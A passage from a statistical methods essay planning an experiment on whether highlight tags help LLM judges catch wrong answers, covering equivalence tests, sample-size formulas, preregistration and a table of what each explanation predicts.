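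Repeated runs need the same care. Three verdicts on one answer mainly measure the judge's consistency, so counting them as three answers would overstate the study's sample size.

### Showing that tags make no useful difference

The lack of a significant gain won't by itself show that tags are useless. Soumik writes that a non-significant result in tests on 400 pairs of answers means "no evidence of effect" at that sample size. To show that any effect is too small to matter, the researchers need an equivalence test.

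The experimenters first choose the smallest effect they would care about. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, advises setting this threshold before seeing the data and justifying it on practical grounds. Three percentage points in either direction is a sensible choice here, for both correct and wrong answers. If 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong, a three-point gain on the wrong answers catches three more errors. That is a small benefit for repeating every question and adding tags, especially when more reasoning raised o3-mini's score on JudgeBench by ten points.

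Someone could reasonably choose a different limit. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, argue that this kind of subjectivity isn't a flaw as long as researchers state and justify their choice. But a stricter limit requires a larger sample. Showing that the effect is within one point would take about 12,800 wrong answers.

The standard method uses two one-sided tests, one to rule out a gain of three points or more and one to rule out a loss that large. Both succeed if the 90% confidence interval lies between −3 and +3. With 2,000 wrong answers and 15% of verdicts changing, the interval extends about 1.4 points on each side of the observed change, so a change smaller than about 1.6 points in either direction would count as too small to matter.

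The HoT experiment could not have passed this test. With 250 wrong answers, the interval would extend four points on each side, which is too wide to fit within the limits even if the observed change were zero.

Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, gives a formula for the sample size when the true effect is zero. For pairs of verdicts, it becomes

*n* = [z(95%) + z(90%)]² × *p* / (margin)²

This gives about 1,430 wrong answers for a three-point margin. Singh's formula uses z(80%) in place of z(90%) and gives only 1,030. It is meant to provide 80% power but provides about 60%, because it ignores that the interval can cross the limit on either side. Singh's published sample sizes are therefore too small by more than a quarter.

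Both formulas assume that tags have no effect. If the true gain is one point, the researchers need about 2,320 wrong answers to show that it is below three points.

An equivalence test and an ordinary test can both succeed. In a much larger study, a gain of 1.5 points might be clearly above zero and clearly below three, which would mean that tags help too little to be worth using. If both tests fail, the study is inconclusive.

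The researchers should run the equivalence tests separately for each judge, because an average near zero could hide opposite effects on different judges, as it may have done in the HoT experiment. To claim that tags have no useful effect on any of the six judges, they would need to pass 12 tests, two for each judge. With 2,000 answers of each kind, the chance of passing them all is only about 42% even if tags do nothing, assuming the tests are independent. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 2,700 answers of each kind.

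### Committing to the plan

Before collecting any verdicts, the researchers publish the prompts, the answers, the list of judges, the rule for extracting verdicts and the analysis code. They name the six main tests and the equivalence margin, and state that they will report everything else as secondary. They also decide how to count replies without a usable verdict, because leaving those replies out could bias the comparison if tags make a judge more likely to break the format.

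Zhang and Yang's study shows the value of doing this. In an unplanned comparison, short notes about a proposal's known flaws seemed to bring the old and new judges' scores closer together, by 0.21 standard deviations. They then fixed a test in advance and tried it on a third pair of judges, and the effect disappeared (−0.08, with a wide interval from −0.49 to +0.33). Zhang and Yang also listed every test they ran, including the failures, and recorded 17 changes to their plan.

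The researchers should also publish every individual verdict. Singh examined 16 claims that a compressed model was as good as the original and found that none was supported by a numerical margin set in advance or by published individual results for the tasks in question.

### What the results could show

The plan should also state what each explanation predicts.

| Explanation | Expected result |
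|---|---|
| Links help the judge check facts | The answerer's tags raise d′ more than repeated questions or random tags do, mainly by exposing misstated facts |
| Highlights make answers look better supported | The answerer's tags lower c, so the judge accepts more correct and wrong answers, and d′ hardly changes |
| Any markup influences the judge | Random tags have the same effect as the answerer's tags |
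| The answerer highlights only what it noticed | Independent tags raise d′, mainly by exposing omissions, and the answerer's tags don't |
| Repetition explains the benefit | The repeated question raises d′ as much as the tagged versions do |
| Judges need new information | Only the checked tags raise d′ |

If an explanation predicts that two versions have the same effect, the researchers need an equivalence test, because the lack of a significant difference doesn't show that the effects are the same.

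Several explanations could be partly right. Tags might expose misstated facts and also make the judge more lenient, which would raise d′ and lower c. The two effects could cancel out on wrong answers, so the researchers would need to look at correct answers too to detect them.

*Justified or Just Convincing?* gives some reason to expect that only the checked tags will help, since its judges benefited from added information but not reliably from a new style. If the checked tags help and the answerer's tags pass the equivalence tests, this would be strong evidence that HoT's links have no useful effect on those judges. If even the checked tags have no effect, the researchers should first look for a problem with the experiment, such as judges ignoring the marks or checks finding too few of the errors.

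A benefit might also appear only in weaker judges, or only when judges don't reason before answering. The developer would then have to compare the cost of tagging with the cost of a stronger judge or more reasoning. The study provides part of that comparison, because it tests every judge on the plain answers, both with and without reasoning first.
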